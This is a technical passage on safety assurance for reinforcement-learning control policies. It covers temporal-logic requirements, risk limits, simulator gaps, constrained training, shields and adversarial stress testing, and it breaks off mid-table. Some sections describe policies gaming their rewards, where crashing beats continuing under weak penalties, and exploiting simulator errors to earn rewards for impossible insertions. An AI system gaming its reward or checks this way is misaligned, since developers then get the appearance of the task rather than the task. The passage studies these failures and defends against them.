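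In their September 2025 slides, Senczyszyn and colleagues state that the drone maintained the minimum separation in the baseline condition, but their later paper reports violations. The paper is probably right, because it gives those violations as a reason for changing the reward. The wind labels also differ. The slides list the 55% success rate under "Heavy Wind", whereas the paper reports 55% for medium wind (9 m/s) and 40% for heavy wind. An assessor should ask for the recorded distances and simulator settings, which would resolve both discrepancies.

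The paper describes a plan to retrain the drone for 3 million more time steps at each wind level, with a penalty for coming too close, but leaves the results to future work. The slides report that success rose from 55% to 95% after the team added wind to the training. If those figures also come from 20 runs, successes rose from 11 to 19, which is very probably a real improvement. The slides don't show whether the retrained drone kept its distance, or how well it now flies in still air.

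### Writing a requirement as a formula

The baseline drone could score 100% while breaking a constraint because the test didn't measure the constraint itself. To prevent this, developers can write the requirement as a formula and have a program check every run against it. Part of Abdulkhaleq's doctoral dissertation, for example, covers translating STPA results automatically into linear temporal logic, which can express the order of events but not deadlines in seconds.

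Signal temporal logic (STL) handles both deadlines and measured quantities. Its basic statements are inequalities about the state of the system, which can describe obstacle clearance, no-fly zones or speed limits, as *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) explains. The operators G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until") specify when the inequalities must hold. Suppose the drone has 60 seconds for its delivery. With d for its distance from the nearest obstacle and g for its distance from the target, both in metres, two of its requirements become

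$$\varphi = G_{[0,60]}\,(d \ge 0.25)\;\wedge\; F_{[0,60]}\,(g \le 0.5)$$

In words, the drone always stays at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and at some point within 60 seconds it comes within 0.5 metres of the target.

A program can also calculate the formula's robustness, a number that measures how far a run is from changing the verdict. The robustness of an inequality is the difference between its two sides, so d ≥ 0.25 has robustness d − 0.25, as *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) sets out. "Always" takes the smallest value over the period, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts. This gives

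$$\rho = \min\Big(\min_{t}\,[d(t)-0.25],\;\; \max_{t}\,[0.5-g(t)]\Big)$$

A positive ρ means that the run meets the requirement, and a negative one that it does not. Three invented runs show how this works:

| Run | Closest to an obstacle | Closest to the target | Separation margin | Delivery margin | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 m | 0.20 m | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.18 m | 0.10 m | −0.07 | 0.40 | −0.07 |
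| C | 1.00 m | 2.00 m | 0.75 | −1.50 | −1.50 |

Run B delivers the package, so it would pass a test that counted only arrivals, but it violates the formula by 7 centimetres. Senczyszyn and colleagues score obstacle avoidance with a penalty equal to this same separation margin multiplied by 20, so they already had the number needed to catch such runs.

Fainekos and Pappas developed the idea for a closely related logic in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009). They wanted to distinguish a signal that comfortably meets its specification from one that "barely" does and would fail with a little added noise. They proved that a signal gets the same verdict as the original if it always differs from the original by less than the original's robustness. In run A, errors of less than 15 centimetres in the distances could not turn the pass into a failure. Search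 algorithms also use robustness, because a run that passes by 2 centimetres is a better starting point for finding a crash than one that passes by 2 metres.

Checking separation between drones is quick. In *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026), a neural network flies a delivery drone among eight others and chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds. The check takes an average of 0.014 seconds for each new segment of the flight.

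However, a correct formula can still produce a wrong result if the simulator records too few points. At 15 m/s, a drone travels 1.5 metres between records taken 0.1 seconds apart. It could clip a branch halfway between two records, and both would show it 0.75 metres away. Fainekos and Pappas derive conditions that rule this out, essentially by requiring a margin larger than the signal can change between samples. Developers can meet these conditions by recording more often.

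If the developers add the speed limit to the formula, the speed margin is in metres per second, and it makes little sense to take the smaller of 0.2 metres and 0.3 metres per second. Dividing each margin by its own limit puts them on a common scale. STL also has no operator for adding up time, so it cannot directly express the delivery vehicle's limit of 20 timesteps in unsafe zones. The simulator can instead keep a running total n of those timesteps, and the formula can require n ≤ 20 throughout.

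### How severity sets the tolerated probability

An STL formula determines whether a single run passes. The full requirement also has to limit how often runs may fail, and that limit should be stricter when the consequences are worse. According to Primatech's *Comparison of HAZOP application guide*, the 2001 edition of the international HAZOP standard defined risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. To keep risk constant, a failure that does 100 times as much harm must be 100 times as rare. Guidance for large transport aircraft tightens the limit by a factor of 100 at each severity level, from roughly one failure per 100,000 flight hours for major failures to one per 10 million for hazardous ones and one per billion for catastrophic ones.

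These limits apply to consequences, whereas the simulator measures hazards. Developers therefore need to estimate how often a hazard leads to each loss. Suppose an operator will tolerate one injury in 10 million flights and one wrecked drone in 100,000. Suppose also that one separation violation in 100 ends in a collision that wrecks the drone, and one such collision in 1,000 injures someone. The highest tolerable probability of a violation per flight is then

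$$\text{for injury: } \frac{10^{-7}}{10^{-2}\times 10^{-3}} = 10^{-2} \qquad\qquad \text{for a wrecked drone: } \frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-2}} = 10^{-3}$$

The drone may violate its required separation on at most one flight in 1,000. The less serious loss sets this limit because a violation leads to it much more often than to the more serious one.

STPA excludes this kind of estimate by design. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method and do not want analysts to argue about how likely the worst case is. If every violation counts as an injury, the limit falls to one flight in 10 million. Developers would need about 3,000 flights without a violation to support the looser limit at 95% confidence, and about 30 million to support the stricter one. The estimates that separate the two limits have to come from accident records or crash tests, because a simulator that contains only a drone and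 trees can't provide them. Whoever approves the system should see those estimates.

The limit must also match the unit of testing. If a flight passes ten trees and each simulated run contains one, a limit of one violation in 1,000 flights becomes about one in 10,000 runs. Late deliveries are less serious than collisions and can have a looser limit, so each half of the formula above should have its own limit.

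### Hazards that no analyst listed

These requirements start from lists of hazards that people write. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) notes that hazard analysis often rests on human reasoning, expert knowledge and simple tools such as checklists. A learned policy may well behave in ways that the analysts did not imagine.

Advocates of disturbance testing reply that it can uncover failures analysts did not predict. In the drone study, replacing the single tree with a cluster of three reduced success to 90% in still air, and the drone violated the required separation several times. Two failures in 20 runs could be chance, but the recorded flight paths gave the team a reason to look further. Testers can likewise vary attributes that have no row in the operating-domain table. If the policy's behaviour changes, the assumption that those attributes don't matter was wrong.

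Disturbance tests are good at finding unexpected causes of a listed harm, but much worse at finding harms missing from the list. For example, a drone might learn to avoid branches by flying at head height along a footpath. It would pass every test of separation from trees, in any wind, and the tests would not detect the danger to people on the ground because no requirement mentions them. Someone watching the recorded flights might notice. Leveson and Thomas advise that an important unsafe action that matches no listed hazard suggests one is missing, and that analysts should add it.

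Another approach extends the analysis to how developers made the policy. Qi and colleagues add data collection, labelling and the network's internal layers to their HAZOP. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends STPA in a similar way, and one of its requirements is to balance exploration and exploitation during training. This may be good advice, but no program can check it on a simulated flight. Testers also cannot vary anything the simulator does not model, such as a lidar's tendency to miss thin branches.

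## Building the simulator and training the policy

Anything the simulator leaves out is missing from training as well as from testing. If the simulated motors respond instantly, the policy gets no practice with slow ones. Adding detail slows the simulator, but training needs it to run fast. At an assumed 50 time steps per second, the forest drone's 20 million steps would take 4.6 days of continuous flight. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) ran 2,048 simulated environments in parallel. That many simulated drones, each running in real time, would complete the 20 million steps in just over three minutes.

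### What developers leave out

Simulating contact between solid objects takes especially heavy computation. Accurately simulating two complex parts can require 1,000 to 10,000 contact points, with a set of equations to solve at each (Tang, Lin and colleagues, *IndustReal*, 2023). Developers save time by using simple shapes and checking for contact only at intervals. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) links such shortcuts to problems on the real machine, where crude shapes lead to wrong gripping forces and idealised motors lead to jerky or delayed movement.

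Another common shortcut is to simulate sensor noise as a random error that is independent at every step. If each distance reading has an error of 10 cm, averaging 25 readings reduces the error to 2 cm. A real sensor may instead read 10 cm too long for a whole second, and averaging over that second doesn't reduce the error. A policy trained only on independent noise may rely on errors cancelling out.

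Simulator shortcuts can also make a good policy look bad. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a robot that correctly puts down a can. The can's speed then jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s in one physics step, with no part of the robot touching it, and the benchmark records a policy failure.

Some developers replace the physics program with a neural network that predicts the robot's next state. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tested one such network for a four-legged robot against a separate physics simulator. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the released network. All 18 predicted the separate simulator's physics better than the original network, both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that failed. Accurate short-range prediction is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is fit for training. A later section covers checking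 simulators against the real machine.

### Domain randomisation

Developers never know the real machine's properties exactly. Domain randomisation deals with this by drawing masses, delays, friction, weather and similar settings afresh for each run. With θ for the settings of one run and p for the distribution that the developers choose, training looks for the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; \pi, \theta\right]\right]$$

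The benefit of training with randomisation and noise may not show up in the simulator. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) trained one policy without either. In a simulator that also had neither, this policy survived 95% of runs, slightly more than the randomised policies did, but on the physical robot it vibrated strongly and fell over at once.

*GzDRL* (2026) measures the trade-off in randomising the simulator during training, using a simulated quadcopter that balances a pendulum. Varying mass, inertia and motor delay by up to 10% reduced the average reward during training from 428 to 398. But over 1,000 test runs with varied settings, the policy trained with this variation averaged 643, compared with 440 for the policy trained without it.

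Training over wider ranges can make a policy too cautious. Suppose a vehicle must always be able to stop within 20 metres, and its policy cannot tell how slippery the road is. Its maximum safe speed is √(2μgd), where μ is the friction coefficient, g is gravity and d is the stopping distance. On a dry road with μ = 0.8, that is 17.7 m/s. If training includes friction down to 0.6, the policy has to stay within 15.3 m/s everywhere. If training includes icy roads with μ = 0.2, the limit drops to 8.9 m/s. A policy that could detect ice would not need to slow down on dry roads.

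A humanoid robot shows the same pattern. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports forward-speed errors of 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. Hamed and colleagues compared four widths on control tasks, only in simulation. The narrowest range kept masses within 15% of nominal, and the widest varied them from 50% to 180% of nominal. Wider ranges did not reliably help, even when the narrower ones excluded the test conditions. The study reported the best training run for each setting, so typical runs may behave differently.

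*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises developers to measure the important dynamics first, then randomise what remains uncertain. *Sim-to-Real* (2018), an early paper on four-legged robots, supports this advice. It reports that random perturbations in training cannot make up for a model that is too far from reality.

Randomisation does not guarantee safety within the chosen ranges either. Training maximises the average reward across runs, so if icy runs are rare and the penalty for crashing is small, the policy with the highest average may be one that crashes on ice.

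### Penalties that make crashing pay

The simplest way to include safety in training is to subtract points for unsafe events, but developers have to decide how many. Suppose a drone loses 1 point per time step and earns 100 for a delivery, and a crash ends the run. With γ = 0.99, a drone that is n steps from its target and flies straight there collects

$$V(n) = 100\gamma^n - \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} = 100\,(2\gamma^n - 1)$$

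| Steps to the target | Flying on | Crashing now, penalty 20 | Crashing now, penalty 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +21 | −20 | −60 |
| 100 | −27 | −20 | −60 |
| 200 | −73 | −20 | −60 |

With a crash penalty of 20, crashing immediately gives a higher return than continuing whenever the target is more than 91 steps away. A penalty of 60 only raises that threshold to 160 steps. A penalty of 100 removes the incentive to crash, because the discounted step penalties always total less than 100.

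If the crash penalty is too large, on the other hand, the drone may never learn to deliver anything. When a crash carries a penalty of 1,000 and hovering forever carries a total penalty of 100, a half-trained drone 50 steps from its target would do better to hover if it crashes on more than about 12% of its attempts.

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars that it could not sense. In preliminary runs, where a collision ended the attempt, policies without an extra safety term eventually collided every time. Hao does not explain why, but ending an attempt early would have avoided further penalties. With the coefficients of the main experiments, an arm that hovers 0.3 metres from its target for all 100 steps loses 35 points before discounting, while the penalty for hitting a pillar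 is 0.2 points.

In the main experiments, the arm could pass through a pillar and lost 0.2 points for every step inside it. The policies learned to pass the pillars with an average clearance of 9.6 mm. They reached the target without a collision on 92.5% of attempts, but on only 9.5% when Hao increased the pillars' radius from 30 to 55 mm. Multiplying the penalty by 50 raised the collision-free success rate with the larger pillars to just 18%.

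The collision penalty is zero for any miss, whether by 1 mm or 1 metre, so it does not train the policy to keep a margin. Hao introduced a penalty that starts 80 mm from the pillar's surface and grows as the arm approaches. Clearance rose to 47.9 mm and success with the thick pillars rose to 89.4%, but paths became about 19% longer.

### Exploiting the reward and the simulator

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. A policy can exploit a flaw in the reward, or it can exploit a bug or gap in the training environment. If Hao's arm did crash to stop losing points, it exploited the reward, because it followed the scoring rules but did the opposite of what they were meant to encourage.

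When Tang and colleagues trained a robot arm to insert pegs into holes with a clearance of 0.5 to 0.6 mm, they had to prevent the policy from exploiting simulator errors. Fast contact simulation lets solid parts sink into each other, so a policy can earn a reward for an insertion that would be impossible with real parts.

The team measured the deepest overlap between parts in each training run. It discarded runs where this exceeded 1 mm and gave the others less weight the deeper the overlap. The resulting policy succeeded in 85% to 88% of simulated trials. Policies trained with only the discarding, only the weighting, or neither succeeded in less than 40%, even when every insertion counted regardless of overlap.

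Reward can rise during training even if the policy has only found a way to earn it without doing the task. To check for this, developers need separate measurements, such as collision counts and overlap depths, and someone should watch a sample of the runs.

### Training with a limit

A penalty sets an exchange rate between danger and reward, and nothing in a safety requirement says what the rate should be. Developers can avoid choosing one by stating the limit itself. A Markov decision process is the mathematical name for the loop of states, actions and rewards. The constrained version adds a cost C and a limit b, and Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, write the problem as

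$$\max_{\pi}\; J^R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^{C}(\pi) \le b$$

J<sup>R</sup> is the expected total reward and J<sup>C</sup> is the expected total cost. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit. *CRAX* (2026), a set of test tasks, has costs for hitting obstacles, speeding, rising too high, touching the ground with the wrong limb and leaving the permitted area.

The usual method of solving the problem combines reward and cost into one expression, the Lagrangian:

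$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J^R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J^{C}(\pi) - b\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The multiplier λ acts as a penalty that the program adjusts during training. As *SGPC* (2026) describes, training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ. With a step size η, the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J^{C} - b)\big)$$

Suppose the delivery vehicle, with its limit of 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, can learn only two routes. On the direct route, it earns 4 points and spends an average of 26 timesteps in the zones. On the detour, it earns 3 points and spends an average of 17. The multiplier starts at 0.10, the same as the fixed penalty in the published reward, and η is 0.01.

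| Round | λ | Direct: 4 − 26λ | Detour: 3 − 17λ | Better route | Updated λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.30 | Direct | 0.10 + 0.01 × (26 − 20) = 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.28 | Detour | 0.16 + 0.01 × (17 − 20) = 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.79 | Detour | 0.13 + 0.01 × (17 − 20) = 0.10 |

In round 1 the vehicle exceeds its limit, so λ rises and the detour becomes the better choice. After round 3, λ is back at 0.10 and the cycle repeats. The average over the three rounds is exactly 20 timesteps, but developers who stop after round 1 get a policy that averages 26.

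In practice the policy still oscillates, though it changes gradually instead of jumping between routes. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes frequent violations to this oscillation and to the delay before λ responds. Its correction, borrowed from control engineering, reduced violations by up to 74%.

The constraint also applies to an average over missions, whereas the vehicle's requirement covers every mission. Developers can get closer to the requirement by setting the cost to 1 for any mission with more than 20 timesteps in the zones and 0 for the rest. J<sup>C</sup> is then the probability that a mission breaks the requirement, and b is the maximum probability tolerated.

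Discounting can weaken the limit further. If the program discounts costs with γ = 0.99, a vehicle that spends timesteps 100 to 125 in a zone has a total cost of 8.4 instead of 26. An assessor should check whether the limit applies to discounted or undiscounted totals.

### Shields

Neither a penalty nor a constraint blocks a dangerous action when the policy chooses it. A shield does, by checking each proposed action and replacing it if necessary. One common type uses a barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a filter that picks the permitted action u closest to the policy's choice:

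$$u^* = \arg\min_{u}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - \pi(x)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

The condition limits how fast the safety margin h may shrink. For the forest drone, h could be the distance to the nearest tree minus the required 0.25 metres. With α = 2 per second, the drone may approach a tree at up to 2 m/s from 1.25 metres away and 1 m/s from 0.75 metres, and it must stop at 0.25 metres. If the policy commands 5 m/s at 1.25 metres, the shield reduces it to 2 m/s. This rule assumes that the drone can change speed instantly, so for a real drone h has to allow for braking distance.

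A shield also needs a safe action to substitute. Tomashevskiy (2026) proves in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* that a shield keeps every action within its cost threshold, assuming such an action always exists. In four simulated driving tasks, the shield reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. Its cost measured closeness to other vehicles, which only approximates the danger of a crash.

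Developers who train a policy with a shield usually have to keep the shield after training. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated quadcopter with one, and every test flight was safe. When they removed the shield after training, no flight was safe. Adding it only after training also made every flight safe, but the drone followed its path 41% to 45% less accurately. The policy and shield are therefore one product, and testing them together provides little evidence about the policy alone.

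### How the methods compare

Yun and colleagues also compared their shield with penalties and constrained training. In one task, a vehicle follows a path that swings 2.5 metres to each side, but it must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre line. In the other, the quadcopter flies a loop that peaks at 3.5 metres under a 3-metre ceiling. Following the path exactly would be unsafe in both tasks. They trained each method with 10 random seeds and tested each policy on 1,000 runs.

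| Method | Vehicle: safe runs | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadcopter: safe runs | Quadcopter: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Shield during training | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

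Constrained policy optimisation, an alternative to the Lagrangian, tries to respect the limit at every update. The high penalty was much safer than either constrained method, though the vehicle followed its path less closely than with the Lagrangian. The comparison puts constrained training at a disadvantage because a single violation makes a run unsafe, while constrained training controls an average cost. It also favours the shield, which had an exact model of the simulated dynamics, because a real quadcopter would not match its model so well.

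Constrained training does better in tasks where the limit is a budget or a final condition. In *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), agents had to collect data and end at set locations. The Lagrangian method needed an average of 18 steps over 10 seeds and three groups of training settings, compared with 106 for a large fixed penalty for failure. Huang and colleagues limited energy use for a small walking robot. The real robot used about 2.3 times less energy than it did with ordinary reward penalties.

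Neither of these results measures safety, but they suggest using constrained training when a quantity, such as time spent in a zone, is allowed to accumulate up to a limit. When a single violation counts as failure, the results of Yun and colleagues favour a high penalty or a shield.

### The luck of the seed

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in a training run, including the network's initial weights and the actions it tries. A run can succeed with one seed and fail with another, even if nothing else changes. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained policies with 100 different seeds on each of 59 simulated tasks. PPO, the method used for the forest drone, failed in 30% of its runs on one of these tasks, swinging up a pendulum.

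Common summary statistics hide how much policies differ between training runs. The standard error shrinks as the number of runs grows, even if the policies differ just as much. For the pendulum, even the range within one standard deviation of the mean did not include the failed runs. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

If 30% of training runs fail, a team that trains three policies has a 34% chance of seeing no failures. With ten policies, the chance drops to 3%. The certified system contains only one set of weights, so the other seeds don't affect its safety directly. They matter when developers retrain, because each new run has the same chance of failing.

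When developers choose the best of several candidate policies by test score, they need to test it again on fresh runs to get an unbiased estimate of its success rate. Suppose ten policies each have a true success rate of 95%, and each flies 100 test runs. The best of the ten scores will average about 98% purely by chance.

### Records for the assessor

| Record | What an assessor can find out |
|---|---|
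| Simulator version, time step, contact settings and local changes | Whether a failure recurs, and whether the policy or the simulator caused it |
| Randomisation ranges and distributions | Which parts of the operating domain the policy never met in training |
| Every version of the reward, costs and limits, with reasons for changes | Whether developers adjusted the reward to pass particular tests |
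| All seeds, including those of failed runs | How often the training method fails |
| Discarded candidates and their scores | How much selection may have inflated the winner's score |
| The shield's version and how often it intervened | How much the policy depends on it |

For contact failures, the simulator needs to record every physics step, because a video may miss the critical moment. The tool in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* records every step, replays the run exactly, and then repeats it with one simulator setting changed.

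The assessor should compare these records with the code. Singh found that the published description of the four-legged robot's learned simulator mentioned two terms in its training objective, whereas the code had seven, four of them active. The configuration file set 500 training iterations, the paper reported 2,500, and the released network was labelled 5,000, so retraining the simulator from the configuration file would stop after a tenth of the labelled number.

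## Searching for situations in which the policy is unsafe

Once training has produced a candidate policy, testers try to make it fail in the simulator, varying the disturbances to find a sequence that makes the system break a safety requirement. They usually treat the policy as a black box, choosing what happens around it and recording what it does without analysing its weights. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) explains that mathematical proofs about the weights are possible for small networks but generally not for networks with millions of weights.

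### Why random runs miss rare failures

The simplest test is to draw disturbances at random, as often as they occur in operation, and wait for a failure, which can take a very long time. ACAS X, for example, tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel et al., 2018) cites simulations of almost six million encounters between aircraft. About one encounter in 5,700 ended in a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. A tester who ran 1,000 of these encounters would have an 84% chance of seeing no near mid-air collision, and would need about 17,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

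Failures like these are rare because several unlikely disturbances have to follow one another. If a drone crashes only after five gusts at particular moments, and each gust has a 10% chance, one run in 100,000 will contain all five.

Testers therefore search for failures deliberately. Corso and colleagues distinguish two search tasks. Let x be a whole sequence of disturbances, f(x) the simulated run that results, and ψ the set of runs that meet the safety requirement. Falsification looks for any failure:

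$$\text{find } x \text{ such that } f(x) \notin \psi$$

Most-likely-failure search looks for the failure with the highest probability p(x):

$$\max_{x}\; p(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) \notin \psi$$

A single failure of any kind disproves the claim that a policy always meets its requirement, but testers can nearly always make a system fail. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. Knowing which failures are likely helps engineers decide which ones to fix. They judge likelihood using probabilities taken from data, such as wind records, or from expert judgement.

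### Using earlier runs to choose later ones

Grid search is the most obvious method, but the grid becomes too large as soon as disturbances change over time. With five possible wind speeds at each of 20 time steps, there are about 95 trillion sequences. Random sampling needs no grid and tries a new value of every setting on every run, which helps if only one or two settings matter. Neither method uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones.

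Optimisation methods use the results of earlier runs to search for disturbances that push a score below zero. The score may be robustness, the margin by which a run meets its requirement. In simulated annealing, the program makes a small random change to a sequence of disturbances and keeps the change if the margin shrinks. If the margin grows by Δ, the program keeps the change with probability e<sup>−βΔ</sup>. With β = 10 per metre, it keeps 37% of changes that add 0.1 metres to the margin but fewer than 1% of those that add 0.5 metres. Keeping some changes that increase the margin lets the program move away from a sequence whose margin no small change can reduce. Evolutionary methods work on a population of sequences, combining those with the smallest margins and altering the results at random.

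Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulators with only a few parameters to vary. After each run, it updates a statistical model that predicts the result of any setting of those parameters and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. A common rule is to test the setting with the highest value of μ + kσ, where μ is the predicted number of failures, σ is the uncertainty and k is the weight given to uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts 3 failures with an uncertainty of 0.5 for one setting, and 2 failures with an uncertainty of 2 for another. With k = 1, the scores are 3.5 and 4, so the program tests the second setting.

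The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts the distribution from which it draws disturbances. Suppose a drone crashes in crosswinds above 11 m/s, and crosswinds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 m/s and a standard deviation of 2 m/s. Random sampling would produce a crash about once in 32,000 runs. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of winds, keeps the 10% that gave the smallest safety margins, and centres the next batch on their average. If the standard deviation stays at 2 m/s, the mean moves from 3 to 6.5 and then to 10 m/s, and about 31% of the runs in the third batch end in a crash. But if the search also narrows the standard deviation to match the winds it kept, each shift is smaller than the last, the mean stalls just below 9 m/s, and the search will probably report no failures.

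### Building a sequence step by step

These optimisers test complete sequences of disturbances, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. Tree search saves effort by building sequences one disturbance at a time and reusing promising beginnings.

A rapidly exploring random tree starts from the initial state of the simulation. The program picks a random target state, finds the nearest state it has already reached, and applies a disturbance that moves the system towards the target. Repeating this spreads the tree through the states the system can reach. This requires a simulator that can restart from a saved state and a sensible measure of distance between states. That measure is hard to define when a state mixes metres, degrees and operating modes. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* describes a method that can use this kind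 of tree and simulates only the part of a run that has changed. The method outperformed the alternatives on a simulated car with a neural-network controller.

Monte Carlo tree search doesn't need a distance between states. Each branch of the tree is a disturbance, and each round has four steps:

1. Starting from the beginning of the run, follow the most promising branches.
2. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it.
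3. Finish the run with random disturbances.
4. Use the total reward to update the value of every branch on the path.

The most promising branch is the one with the highest value of

$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

Q is the average reward that followed the branch, n is the number of times the program has tried the branch, and N is the number of visits to the point where the branch starts. The second term is larger for branches tried less often, and c sets the weight of that term. When disturbances are continuous, the program must also limit the number of branches, or it would never try any of them twice. The settings that Lee and colleagues used allow about 25 branches after 100 visits.

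The FAA supplied ACAS X to Lee's team as a compiled program that hid its internal state, so the team could not save the state and return to it. Instead, their search chose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at every step. The same seeds reproduce the same run, so the search could return to any earlier point by rerunning the simulation from the start with the same seeds.

### Adaptive stress testing

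Adaptive stress testing treats the search for the most likely failure as a reinforcement learning problem. A second learner, the adversary, chooses the disturbances and earns a reward when the system under test fails. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that an adversary using a neural network found likelier failures than one using tree search, and did so more efficiently.

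Lee and colleagues define the adversary's reward for a disturbance x in state s as

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run has ended in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run has ended without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{while the run continues} \end{cases}$$

R<sub>E</sub> is a bonus for causing a failure, and d is the miss distance, or how close the run came to failure. The third term is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so summing this term over a run gives the log-likelihood of the whole sequence of disturbances. Rewards are undiscounted because discounting would reduce the penalty for unlikely disturbances late in a run.

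An invented encounter shows how the terms work together. Two aircraft will pass over the same point after three time steps, and the intruder starts 250 feet below the other. At each step, the intruder flies level with probability 0.8, climbs gently by 100 feet with probability 0.199, or climbs hard by 200 feet with probability 0.001. The avoidance system alerts too late to help. A final gap of less than 100 feet counts as a failure, and R<sub>E</sub> is 10.

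| Intruder's moves | Final gap | Probability | Sum of logs | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, level, level | 250 feet | 0.512 | −0.67 | −250 | −250.67 |
| Level, level, gentle climb | 150 feet | 0.127 | −2.06 | −150 | −152.06 |
| Level, gentle climb, gentle climb | 50 feet | 0.032 | −3.45 | 10 | 6.55 |
| Level, level, hard climb | 50 feet | 0.00064 | −7.35 | 10 | 2.65 |

The first two runs both miss, but the adversary scores higher for the closer one, so it learns which direction leads to failure. The last two runs end with the same gap and earn the same bonus, but the run with two gentle climbs scores 3.9 points more than the run with one hard climb because it is about 50 times as likely.

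The result depends on the scale of the terms. If the tester set the bonus to zero and measured distance in thousands of feet, the uneventful first run would score −0.92, higher than both failures, and the adversary would learn to do nothing. The signs matter too. Corso and colleagues present the reward as a cost to minimise but leave the sign of the logarithm unchanged. Taken literally, their formula would favour the least likely disturbances.

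The most likely single failure may not belong to the most common kind. Suppose one failure sequence has a probability of one in a million, and another kind of failure has 10,000 variants, each with a probability of one in a billion. A search for the most likely failure returns the first, although the second kind is ten times as likely in total.

### The original tests of ACAS X

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X while the FAA was still developing it. They took 100 starting positions for two aircraft from a statistical model based on radar records, and ran 2,000 simulations from each. The simulated pilots always obeyed climb and descend instructions, but took five seconds to respond to the first and three seconds for later ones. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction.

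The search found a near collision from 18 of the 100 starting positions. Random simulation from the same kind of starting positions, with the same computing time, found none. In a separate test with three aircraft, the search found near collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. These figures are not failure rates, because the search looks for failures and the starting positions were likely to lead to a near collision. The published likelihoods, such as 5.3 × 10<sup>−18</sup> for one encounter, are probability densities, so they can help to rank failures but do not give the chance that each will happen.

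The team also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace, did not. They kept the ten highest-scoring runs from each of 2,700 starting positions. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of these runs, and TCAS alone failed in 39 when the team reversed the search. Runs from the same starting position resemble one another, so it is better to compare the number of starting positions that led to these failures, which was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. If the systems were equally vulnerable to the search, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in 20.

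### Searches of learned policies

Later work applied similar methods to neural networks. *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) tested a learned policy that keeps aircraft apart by changing their speeds. Each simulated episode had 30 aircraft on two crossing routes. One search trained an adversary to fly some of the aircraft, and another used Bayesian optimisation to vary the speed limits. A third search combined the two in a hierarchy, where an upper level chose the minimum speed and the number of hostile aircraft, and a lower level flew those aircraft.

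| What the search controlled | Failed aircraft per episode, guided search | Failed aircraft per episode, random choices |
|---|---|---|
| One aircraft | 2.02 | 1.20 |
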